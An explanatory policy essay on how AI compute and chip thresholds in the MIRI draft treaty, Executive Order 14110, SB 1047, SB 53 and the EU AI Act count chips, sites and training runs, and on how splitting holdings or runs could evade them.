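# Threshold splitting and aggregation rules in AI agreements

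## How a threshold can be split and what an aggregation clause does

Agreements and laws on artificial intelligence often impose light duties, or none, below a numerical threshold. For example, a developer takes on duties when it trains a model with more than a stated amount of computation, or an owner must declare its AI chips when it holds more than a stated quantity. Someone who wants to avoid these duties can split one large activity or holding into parts that each stay below the threshold. The usual legal answer is an aggregation clause, a provision that counts the parts together against the threshold. Whether such a clause works depends on what it counts and on whether an inspector can prove that the parts belong together.

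Drafters accept this weakness because thresholds exempt small users. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) estimates that a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a threshold in that range applies only to developers with large budgets. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues make the same argument for sparing small companies, universities and individual researchers in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. They treat the threshold as a filter for deciding which models get closer scrutiny, not as proof that a model is dangerous.

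Thresholds also limit how much regulators have to inspect. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, more than 200 models had passed 10²³ operations by 2025, up from two in 2017, and every model covered by the rules makes work for the regulator and the developer. A threshold for physical chips is limited by how small a set of chips can be found. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants a halt to the most advanced AI development. The drafters judge that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult. Their draft would require monitoring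 of any set of chips with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips (a "covered chip cluster"). Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, which few hobbyists spend, and the drafters didn't set the threshold lower partly because smaller sets would be even harder to find.

Any such threshold gives owners a reason to split their holdings, because all the duties begin at once when it is reached. Under the MIRI draft, twenty H100s in one room must sit in a declared facility that inspectors can enter, while ten can stay where they are. The owner of twenty can avoid these duties by dividing the set, losing only the convenience, and perhaps some of the speed, of having the chips together. A lower threshold would force the owner to divide the chips into more and smaller groups, but it would not prevent splitting. It would also cover more small users, and the smaller groups are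 the hardest for inspectors to find.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that splitting is impractical for the largest models. A new generation of models generally needs about ten times the computation of the last. If the threshold sits just above today's models, a developer would have to spread the next one over more than ten cloud companies to keep each share below it, and few companies have that much capacity to rent out. This argument holds as long as the next model needs about ten times the threshold. However, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a level of ability that takes ten times the threshold today would take about 1.1 times the threshold in two years, and splitting the work into two parts would be enough to stay below it. The argument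 doesn't apply to small holdings of chips, since many places can house sixteen H100s.

### Four things to count, and the units

A rule's regulated object is the thing it counts. AI rules count chips, sites, training runs or companies, and each can be split in a different way. An owner can split a holding of chips by spreading them around, and a builder can split a site by putting up a second one. A developer can split a training run by dividing the calculation into stages or among several places (distributed training). A company can split itself by forming subsidiaries, which takes paperwork but doesn't require moving any hardware. Chips are the only one of these objects that an inspector can pick up and check for a serial number. Even a rule about data centers can use different objects. Heim and colleagues aim their proposals primarily at the legal entity that owns and operates the buildings,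 rather than at the physical locations.

A training run is measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled, so the chip's speed corresponds to the car's speed.

US export controls measure speed by total processing performance (TPP), which corrects for the number format. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so a raw speed would depend on the format the seller chose to quote. The formula is:

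TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The factor of 2 is there because a multiply-accumulate is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824 (or 15,840 with the speed rounded to 990). A chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long has the same TPP. One H100-equivalent is that much capacity on any hardware, so two chips with half the TPP of an H100 count as one H100-equivalent.

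The compute used in a training run depends on how many chips are used and for how long. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working in an 8-bit format at half their theoretical speed, need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where their draft begins to monitor training, and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where it forbids training. A limit on chips therefore also limits training, provided the chips stay in sets of 16. If 64 of them worked together without losing efficiency, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months.

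### Five choices in an aggregation clause

The drafter of an aggregation clause has to decide what to add up. Hardware has more than one property that matters for training. The MIRI draft sums both the computing capacity and the memory of a set of chips, and either total can put the set over the threshold. Its drafters included memory to make illicit training across small sets harder. For training runs, the drafter has to decide which stages to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the EU's AI Act as using a cumulative count that includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, as long as they come before the model's release.

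Aggregation clauses also differ in the period they cover. A clause can add up what someone holds on one day, what someone buys in a year, or everything that goes into one model, however long it takes. If the period is short, a buyer can stay under the threshold by spreading purchases across several periods, but a long period combines unrelated projects into one total. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports a proposal for cloud companies to keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

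An aggregation clause must also define whose activity counts toward the total. The total may cover one customer account, one company, or every company under the same ultimate parent (the firm at the top of an ownership chain). In a treaty, it may cover everyone in a country. The more broadly the clause applies, the more it relies on records that tie accounts and subsidiaries to real people. Heim and colleagues list linking cloud accounts to individuals and entities among the unsolved problems.

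The linking test states when separate parts count as one. The link can be common ownership, a shared building, a fast network connection, or a workload that runs on all the parts together. A clause may accept any one of these links or require several. If it requires several, parts that lack even one of the required links are counted separately.

The last choice is whether the clause depends on what the person responsible knew. A strict clause applies whenever the sum exceeds the threshold, while a milder one applies only if that person knew of the other parts. For example, a landlord might rent space in one building to four tenants, each with a set of chips. If the rule counts by site and ignores knowledge, the landlord may be running a covered facility without knowing what the tenants' machines do.

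### Proving a sum and proving a purpose

An anti-evasion clause, unlike an aggregation clause, forbids arranging one's affairs in order to stay below the threshold, whatever the parts add up to. To enforce an aggregation clause, a regulator must prove that the parts meet the linking test and together exceed the threshold. The owner's reasons are irrelevant unless the drafter has added a mental element. To enforce an anti-evasion clause, the regulator must show why the owner chose the arrangement, using evidence such as how the owner held the chips before the rule existed, when the arrangement changed, internal messages, and employee testimony.

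The MIRI draft contains both an aggregation clause and a purpose rule. Its definition counts chips together if they share a location or a network, and a separate paragraph forbids parties to "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips to evade" the duty to declare them. The purpose rule covers an owner who breaks up a cluster of 64 H100s a month before the duty begins, even if the new sets have no connection with one another, but not a university that bought four sets for four departments. However, the purpose must be proved, so an owner with a plausible business reason for the division is hard to convict.

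In financial law, splitting transactions to avoid a bank's report is called structuring, and Heim and colleagues applied the word to training runs in 2024. The AI version is now called compute structuring, which Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, define as a technique in which developers "split or modify compute workloads for the purpose of avoiding regulation". Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, use the term for a run that a developer divides into smaller workloads and executes in parallel with different cloud companies, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses it in much the same way.

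Seferis and Fist's definition of structuring includes a purpose, so it excludes much ordinary splitting. Kryś and colleagues point out that leading developers already train across several data centers, and that the difficulty of getting enough electricity at one location pushes them to do so. A developer that splits a run for this reason is not structuring. But a developer that wanted to avoid a threshold could give the same explanation, which is a reason to prefer proving the total over proving the purpose wherever the records allow it.

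### Sixty-four chips in four sets

Suppose a rule covers any set of more than 16 H100s, and someone holds 64 of them as four sets of 16. The whole holding cost about $2 million at mid-2025 prices. Each set taken alone stands exactly at the line and falls outside the rule. (The MIRI draft is slightly untidy at this point. It covers capacity "greater than 16" and exempts capacity "less than 16", which leaves a set of exactly 16 in neither group.)

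| The rule counts by | Sum | Result | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 16 at each of four sites, or 64 if all share one | Outside the rule if the sites are separate, covered if the sets share one | Register of chip locations and serial numbers, checked on the spot |
| Owner | 64 | Covered, however far apart the sets are | Sales and custody records, with company ownership records if subsidiaries hold the chips |
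| Joint work | 64 while the sets run one workload, otherwise 16 each | Covered only during the joint work | Network traffic between the sets, workload logs, billing records |

Counting chips by site is the easiest method to inspect, but also the easiest to evade by splitting chips between sites. The word "site" is also open to dispute, since two buildings on one campus may be one site or two. Counting by owner prevents this kind of evasion, but the total is 64 whether the chips are training a single model or doing four unrelated jobs. If four subsidiaries hold a set each, the regulator must also trace them to a common parent.

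Of the three facts, joint work is the closest to the rule's purpose but also the least stable. Chips have to be physically moved and ownership changes through documents, but four separate sets of chips can start on one workload overnight. Their owner can go from compliance to breach within a day without buying or moving anything, so a single visit proves little and the evidence has to be continuous. If one cloud company hosts all four sets, Heim and colleagues consider detection relatively straightforward, because that company can already see what all of them are doing. If each set has a different host, Kryś and colleagues suggest monitoring how much data each set exchanges and with which internet addresses, though they expect this to be hard unless the hosts share information.

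### Who is hiding, and from whom

The same four sets raise different problems depending on who holds them. When a private actor hides chips from its own government, other people usually have the records, because a distributor sold the chips and technicians installed them. Scher and colleagues expect governments to use sales and financial records, compulsory reporting and interviews with people who build data centers, and to send in the police where they suspect concealment.

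*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* separates the cloud tenant, who controls only the software it runs on rented machines, from the operator, who controls the hardware. Because tenants leave traces with the cloud company, Seferis and Fist conclude that detecting compute structuring is probably feasible with what cloud companies can realistically observe. That conclusion depends on each company recognising training on its own machines, and the telemetry paper warns that this defence fails if tenants can disguise their training. Ansari notes that provider records also do not cover chips on a company's own premises and are not added up across providers. Where a developer owns its data centers, the regulator has no independent record keeper to rely on, and Heim and colleagues turn to whistleblowers and direct inspection instead.

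A government that hides chips from other parties to a treaty is much harder to catch than a private owner, because the government itself holds the records that would expose it. It can leave chips out of the national register and excuse their buyer from reporting. Counting by owner is also much less useful, because a state could be said to control everything on its territory, and almost any country's total would exceed 16 chips. That leaves location and joint work as grounds for aggregation, and outsiders have to establish these for themselves. Scher and colleagues concede that moving chips into declared facilities may not give enough assurance if a country undermines its own process, and they turn to intelligence gathering and to challenge inspections, which one party can request at a place it suspects. Technical help is some way off, as Ansari finds that the hardware tools treaties need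 most, such as on-chip meters that count operations, are also the least mature.

An aggregation clause can also catch small holders who are not trying to evade the rule. A university with four departments that each hold 16 chips exceeds the threshold if the rule counts chips by owner, even though no department may know what the others have. Under the MIRI draft, chips covered by the rule may have to move to a larger data center, while their owner keeps using them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this is too burdensome, because renting remote machines is already common, but a laboratory with sensitive data might disagree. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers more small holders. A drafter can protect them by narrowing the test for linking holdings, by requiring that holders know about the linked holdings, or by requiring only registration when the total consists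 of small holdings. However, someone who splits holdings to evade the rule can use these protections too. For example, a rule that exempts the university because its departments did not know about each other's chips also exempts a company that deliberately keeps its departments from knowing.

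## How draft treaties and laws count chips and sites

Whether four sets of chips count as one holding or four depends on a few words in a definition. The MIRI draft, which has two published versions, contains such a definition. The first version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in 2025 on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The current one is the agreement by Scher and colleagues. In both, Article II defines a covered chip cluster, and Article V gives each state that joins 120 days to find every such cluster on its territory and bring it into a declared facility. The 2025 text gives the monitoring to a new international agency. In the current text, the parties do the monitoring themselves, coordinated by a technical body under a council that initially consists of the United States and China.

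### Three ways to join chips

The definition in *Article II* from If Anyone Builds It covers any set of AI chips, or any "networked cluster", with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their host machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), or if someone has networked them to perform workloads together.

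Capacity is the sum of each chip's TPP, so the threshold is 16 × 15,840 = 253,440 TPP. (The text also gives the threshold as 15,840 trillion operations per second. This matches a single H100's TPP by coincidence, because the threshold is 990 times sixteen chips and the H100's TPP is 990 times sixteen bits.) The sum uses each chip's rated speed, so poorly connected chips still count in full.

The same-place test covers chips that share a building, whether or not they are connected. One of the drafters' examples is three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building, for a total of 24 chips. Two such servers hold exactly 16, which meets the threshold but doesn't exceed it. An inspector has to count the chips, identify the model and show that they are in the same place, but doesn't need evidence of what they are used for. The test is unclear for two buildings on one campus, because the draft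 doesn't define "co-located".

The bandwidth test handles many campuses because it depends on how much data the connections can carry, regardless of which buildings the chips are in. An inspector can determine this capacity from cables, switches and network contracts without reading any traffic. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the threshold is 25 Gbit/s because that is slower than the connections inside AI clusters but faster than almost any internet line to a home or to a building that isn't a data center.

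However, the test adds up the connections between hosts but does not specify which hosts to include. Two universities with a fast research link might pass it even if their chips have never exchanged data. On a literal reading, many sites with ordinary internet lines could also pass it together, even though no two of them would pass as a pair.

The joint-workload test has no minimum speed and no maximum distance, so it is the one that covers distributed training over ordinary internet lines. It is also the hardest to prove, because the inspector needs evidence that one set exchanged work with another. MIRI admits this weakness. The 2025 definition already forbade training across many small unregistered sets, but if inspectors had found one, its holder could have denied doing anything prohibited.

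Because meeting one test is enough, inspectors can rely on whichever is easiest to prove. Ownership is not one of the tests, so they treat one company's four unconnected sets of chips in four cities as four small sets. The definition applies to the chips as they are on the day of inspection, not over a period, so Article V has to cover owners who move them.

### Is "any set of AI chips" too broad?

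The definition covers "any set of AI chips" above the threshold before it mentions networked clusters. Taken literally, these words don't require the chips to be connected, so any 17 H100s in the world would count as a set. Every country with more than 16 H100s would then have a covered cluster, and the three tests would have no effect.

Other parts of the draft are evidence against this reading. Article V lets small sets stay outside declared facilities as long as nobody aggregates or networks them into a covered cluster. It also forbids breaking up a covered cluster so that it no longer qualifies as one. Neither rule would make sense if chips counted together wherever they were. "Any set" therefore probably means chips that already share a location or are connected. A state in a dispute could argue otherwise, but the drafters could remove the doubt by deleting the phrase. If they want ownership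 to count as a link, they should add it as a fourth test.

The term "AI chip" is just as open. The 2025 text includes hardware that was not designed for AI but could be repurposed for it, and leaves the precise definition to an annex. If a graphics card had a tenth of an H100's capacity, an office building with 161 of these cards would exceed the threshold under the same-place test, even if every card was in a designer's workstation.

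Scher and colleagues reply that no clear boundary separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they use total capacity. If chips could be configured to train or run AI and their combined capacity exceeds the threshold, the agreement requires monitoring. The drafters accept that this covers machines that have nothing to do with AI, and they mention military and intelligence data centers. Article VII allows less invasive monitoring of such sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues also argue that the threshold is high enough to spare ordinary people, since very few individuals own more than 16 H100s.

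That answer is workable for a military data center, whose staff can negotiate an inspection procedure, but weaker for the office building, where perhaps nobody has thought to add up the graphics cards. An annex that left out workstation cards would help, but an evader could then collect those cards freely.

### Why the line is at sixteen

The drafters chose sixteen partly so that a set just below the line would need a very long time to train anything the draft prohibits. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and they assume that training achieves half of this:

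16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

At that rate, the set reaches 10²² operations in about 630,000 seconds, the 7.3 days given earlier. Reaching 10²⁴ takes 100 times as long, or about two years.

If Anyone Builds It calls these assumptions "realistic but optimistic", meaning that achieving them would be a good result for someone training a model. An H100 runs half as fast with 16-bit numbers, which doubles both times to about two weeks and four years. The arithmetic also assumes that the sixteen chips work alone, whereas an evader would add more sets of chips.

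Even a holder whose sixteen H100s work alone could break one of the draft's prohibitions in much less than two years, without ever exceeding the chip threshold. The draft has a lower limit of 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model, and sixteen H100s reach it in 73 days.

Better algorithms shorten the times further. Scher and colleagues point out that if the threefold yearly trend mentioned earlier holds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring also falls by a factor of three each year, so a threshold of sixteen would become about five after one year. This is one of their reasons for restricting AI research as well as training.

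They also expect that the threshold might have to be lowered, possibly to eight H100-equivalents. Sixteen is already twice the size the book describes as clearly safe. Both versions let the head of the technical staff change the cluster size immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. In the 2025 text, a majority of the 15-member council could approve it. In the current text, the United States and China each have a veto, so either could block a lasting change.

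### The memory limit

The most important change to the definition came in 2026, when the drafters added memory as a second way to exceed the threshold. An H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with the processor, so the new limit of 16 H100s' worth is 16 × 80 = 1,280 GB.

Memory matters because, as Kryś and colleagues describe, developers usually train several copies of a model at once, each on part of the data, and then synchronise the copies. A small set of chips can hold a larger copy if it has more memory. The old definition counted only speed, but memory doesn't always increase in proportion to speed from one chip to another. Someone could have kept sixteen chips as fast as an H100 but with twice the memory, for a total of 2,560 GB, without exceeding the threshold. Under the new definition, the ninth such chip puts the set over the threshold.

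MIRI bases the change on a review of published research and on a simulator that extrapolates the results of published experiments to networks larger than anyone has tried. According to the simulation, the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered chips and forces the evader to use five times as many sites. The operation would then need tens of thousands of sites, and any of the technicians who had to visit them could report it.

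These figures come from a blog post summarising a report MIRI had not yet published, and they extrapolate to untried scales, so they could be too high or too low. Even if they are right, doubling the cost would deter a company more than a determined state. MIRI overstates the amendment's effect by saying it closes the loophole. The amendment makes each permitted set of chips smaller but doesn't change the test for whether sets are linked, so an inspector who finds one small set still has to prove that it works with others.

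Parts of the agreement also don't yet reflect the amendment. The appendix on locating chips still defines a covered cluster by computing capacity alone, and the short restatement in Article V mentions only capacity. A state with chips that exceed the memory limit but not the capacity limit could use these passages to argue that it had nothing to declare. This would be a serious defect in a signed treaty, but it is easy to correct.

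*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, considers what they could do if a memory limit proved insufficient. They could lower the size below which a cluster needs no monitoring, though this would make tracking chips more difficult and more intrusive. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, which a competent adversary might evade, or give the task to intelligence agencies. Smaller clusters would mean more pieces to find, while the other two measures are ways to look for evidence that the pieces work together, which the joint-workload test requires.

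### Article V: dividing, moving and scattering chips

Article V deals with states and owners who respond to the threshold by rearranging their chips. One of its measures is the purpose rule against disaggregating, concealing or reassigning chips. To prove disaggregation, an inspector has to show that the chips once formed a cluster. A company that buys sixteen chips at a time and never puts the sets together hasn't disaggregated anything, so a charge against it would have to rest on concealment or on proof that the sets worked together.

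The rule also binds states, not private owners. If a company divides its cluster, the agreement holds the state responsible for letting undeclared chips remain on its territory, while the company's liability depends on national law. Scher and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, for which the United States passed a law in 1998 to bring its companies into compliance. An AI agreement would need similar laws in every country that joins, and a national definition narrower than the treaty's would allow some splitting.

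An owner with more chips than the threshold allows could rotate them, moving some to another site before each inspection so that no building is over the threshold on the day of the count. Article V lets small sets stay outside declared facilities only if nobody rotates them among sites "to defeat monitoring". As with disaggregation, an inspector must show that the rotation had that purpose.

A neighbouring paragraph is easier to enforce because it requires 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips. Under the 2025 text, a transfer could proceed once the agency had had a chance to observe it, but the current text requires the technical body's approval. Except in emergencies, moving chips without approval is therefore a breach, whatever the reason. Finding a chip's serial number in an unexpected building would be good evidence of such a move.

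The register in Article V is less useful against splitting. States must list the location, type, quantity and connections of their chips, with serial numbers where these exist, and update the list at least every 90 days. But the register covers only chips in covered clusters, so it omits the small sets that an inspector would need to add up. One accounting rule does help with sets near the threshold: broken or surplus chips count as working until the technical body has certified their destruction, so an owner can't get below sixteen just by declaring a few chips broken or surplus.

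Another paragraph forbids a state to house AI chips in so many places that monitoring them all becomes infeasible. This rule applies without proof of the state's purpose or of a link between the places. But it sets no numerical limit, and feasibility depends on the number of inspectors as well as the state's conduct. A state accused of scattering its chips could answer that the technical body should hire more people. The technical body's power to request further consolidation is more useful, because the body can use it without first establishing a breach.

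To detect new clusters assembled from small purchases, states must make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales and aggregation. The drafters' notes apply this to sales of more than one H100-equivalent. A state that monitors sales competently has complied even if a hidden cluster forms, so another state that wants to complain must show that the monitoring was poor.

The drafters considered but rejected requiring owners to register every such chip and sale. They expect few loose chips to remain once states have catalogued the clusters, and they count on whistleblowers to reveal new ones. This is plausible for newly made chips, because Article VI has inspectors track them from the factory until they are installed in a declared cluster. It is more doubtful for older chips. The appendix estimates that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China,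 and even the lower figure is enough for 6,250 sets of sixteen. Many of these chips are presumably in larger data centers, where inspectors are more likely to find them, but the estimate is still hard to reconcile with light rules on sales.

The timetable has a similar problem. Article V allows 120 days for all covered clusters, but under the appendix, the search for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents is expected to last until the second year. Until then, an inspector who found 40 undeclared H100s couldn't easily tell evasion from a slow inventory.

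If a state suspects that several small sets are working together, it can ask for a challenge inspection. In the 2025 text, a majority of the 15-member council could approve one, and the inspected state then had 24 hours to give access. Article III of the current version leaves approval to the smaller council and requires consensus for its proactive decisions. On a strict reading, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. MIRI says the two powers can carry out random inspections and inspect suspected sites, so the drafters may intend a looser rule, but the text should make this clear.

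Article VIII instead restricts research into distributed training. The 2025 text restricted all such methods. The current text covers only methods that would allow the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and training methods specifically optimised to evade the thresholds. Slowing progress in distributed training would make the draft less dependent on the joint-workload test. But Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI has already used several data centers to train GPT-4.5, and Google to train Gemini 1.5. A research ban would therefore come too late to prevent the practice altogether.

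### The single data center in US Executive Order 14110

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, took a much narrower approach. It imposed reporting duties for large computing clusters. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes the covered cluster as a single data center with networking of 100 Gbit/s and a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that capacity takes about 50,000 H100s on 8-bit numbers, which is roughly 3,000 times the threshold in the MIRI draft, and about 100,000 on 16-bit numbers. The reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under the order also combined a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second with a networking speed.

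The MIRI draft counts chips together if they share any one of its links, but the order required all of its conditions to be met. One condition was that the chips be at a single site, so capacity at different sites could not be added together. Suppose a company has two data centers with 40,000 H100s each and a very fast connection between them. On 8-bit numbers, each can perform about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, and together they can perform 1.6 × 10²⁰. Neither would have been a covered cluster under the order, even if a regulator had complete records showing that both worked on one model every day.

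The same condition affected one of the order's rules on models. Harned notes that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the part of the order on malicious cyber activity applied only if a single data center of that capacity did the training. A company could therefore have used more than 10²⁶ operations across its two sites and stayed outside that rule. It could have done so without intending to evade the rule, simply because one site was short of power.

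California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that never became law, used the same networking and capacity figures but did not require a single data center. Under its definition, the company's two sites would count together if the connection between them was fast enough.

| Text | Line | What joins the parts | Two linked sites of 40,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, 2025 text | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Same place, more than 25 Gbit/s between hosts, or joint workloads | Covered, separately and together |
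| MIRI draft, current text | The same, or more than 1,280 GB of memory | The same three tests | Covered, separately and together |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁰ operations per second | A single data center and 100 Gbit/s networking | Not covered |
| SB 1047 | 10²⁰ operations per second | 100 Gbit/s networking | Covered if the connection between the sites is fast enough |

The single-site condition was simpler to apply. A data center operator could tell from its own equipment whether it had to report, and a regulator could check by visiting one address. A rule that adds up several sites also needs a test for which connections between them count, and the US rule of November 2026 has its own. This would add little work at the executive order's scale, because few companies own tens of thousands of H100s, but under the MIRI draft, the tests would apply to sets of chips that cost half a million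 dollars.

### Caps built into the hardware

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a worldwide means of halting AI development, discusses preventing chips from being linked instead of proving that they were. Under this "fixed set" approach, regulators would limit the bandwidth between chips, or the number of chips that can communicate during a training run. Manufacturers would build the limit into the chip, or the facility's equipment would enforce it. An inspector would then check whether the limiter worked, which is simpler than reconstructing what many chips had done together.

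But the proposal acknowledges that a developer could get around such a cap by dividing a run into many smaller tasks that each stay within the cluster-size limit but together exceed the training threshold. It predicts that fixed sets will quickly become less effective as distributed training improves, and recommends them only in combination with mechanisms that track or limit total computation over time.

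One way to aggregate is to track total computation, adding up the work done wherever the chips are. This would count the two data centers in the example above together even if nothing connected them, as long as the same developer used both. It still requires a rule on whose use to add together, and a measurement from every chip. The MIRI draft lets its technical body restrict bandwidth and monitor use, but only in declared facilities. Sets of chips below the threshold are subject to neither, so their work would be missing from the total.

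## How draft treaties and laws count training runs and developers

A rule that adds up computation has to define a training run, which has no natural boundary. Developers usually begin with pre-training, in which a model acquires general abilities from a very large body of data. They then train it further, often in several rounds and sometimes after release. This later training may be fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and changes its parameters to raise the scores.

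Other computation improves a model without changing its parameters directly. One model can generate synthetic data to train another. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger "parent", gaining abilities that originally took far more computation to produce. Developers can also merge separately trained models, for instance by averaging their parameters.

Suppose a developer trains a parent model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, uses 10²⁴ FLOP to generate data with it, and trains a smaller model on that data with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The smaller model's total is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP if only its own training counts, 6 × 10²⁴ if generating the data also counts, and 2.6 × 10²⁵ if the parent's training counts too. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for choosing among such totals. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run and leave out earlier test runs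 and later fine-tuning.

### What the EU adds up

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate cumulative training compute. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

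As a general rule, providers count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This covers every stage of training and the generation of any synthetic data that the public can't access. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the computation used to generate all 100. If a provider merges several models, it adds up the training computation for each of them, so two models trained separately with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each count as 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP once merged. If it starts from existing weights (a model's trained parameters), it includes the computation that produced them.

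Providers can leave out evaluations, failed experiments from which only the staff learned something, and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning. They can also leave out the training of a parent model used in distillation, and the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data.

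Of these exclusions, the one for distillation matters most for splitting. In the example above, the smaller model counts as 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold, although it was distilled from a parent at twice the threshold. The guidelines are a little unclear if one company makes both models. They list distillation among the techniques that blur where a model begins and ends, and they treat everything a provider does after its large pre-training run as work on the same model. The Commission could therefore argue that the smaller model shares its parent's classification, while the provider would point to the exclusion.

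The Act also lets the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. A developer that stayed below the threshold by distilling a model or dividing its work could therefore still face the same duties, but only after the Commission noticed and assessed the model.

The provider must make the first estimate before the large pre-training run starts, because developers plan and reserve computing capacity in advance. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the estimate to two significant digits and the method used. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep monitoring the total for as long as the model is in use.

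The Commission, acting through its AI Office, is the only body that can enforce these duties. If a provider fails to give a required notification, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider. According to the guidelines, these enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can also request technical documentation on how a provider trained a model. However, providers of free, open-source models don't have to keep this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. If such a provider claims a total of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the best document for checking the claim may not exist, and the AI Office would have to use its other investigative powers.

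### When another company continues the training

Under the guidelines, all later training by the original provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, interprets this to mean that such training never creates a new model, before or after release. A provider therefore can't restart the count by calling the next stage a new product.

The rule for unrelated companies is much more lenient. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant, and the European Commission's indicator of significance is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* says companies will become providers this way only in exceptional circumstances. The threshold is relative because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for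 a large model than for a small one, so companies modifying large models would have reached a fixed threshold more easily.

This leaves a gap near 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another trains it further with 2 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, but the second company used only 22% as much compute as the first and isn't a provider. The first company didn't do the extra training, so it has no reason to notify the Commission. If the second company had used 4 × 10²⁴, or 44% as much, it would have become a provider. Because it started from existing weights, it would also have had to count the first company's compute, for a total of 1.3 × 10²⁵.

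If three unrelated companies in turn each added 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the same model, they would bring it to 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although none had used more than 30% of the original model's training compute. The guidelines don't provide for adding these modifications together. The Commission expects few modifications to reach a third of the original compute at present and says it may revise its approach as companies use more compute for them.

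If a modifier can't reasonably be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk. For other general-purpose models it is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, because the Commission uses 10²³ FLOP as its indicator that a model is general-purpose.

### California and New York

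California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has a threshold ten times as high. According to the text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes computation for the original training run and for any "material modifications" the developer later makes to an existing model, such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The law doesn't mention synthetic data, distillation or merging, so lawyers would have to argue about whether each counts as training or as a material modification.

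Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises the rule as cumulative compute from initial training and later modifications. That is right for one company working on its own model. When several companies work on a model, the rule is narrower, because a "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold. SB 53 has no equivalent to the separate rule for such cases in the vetoed SB 1047, under which fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have produced a distinct covered model.

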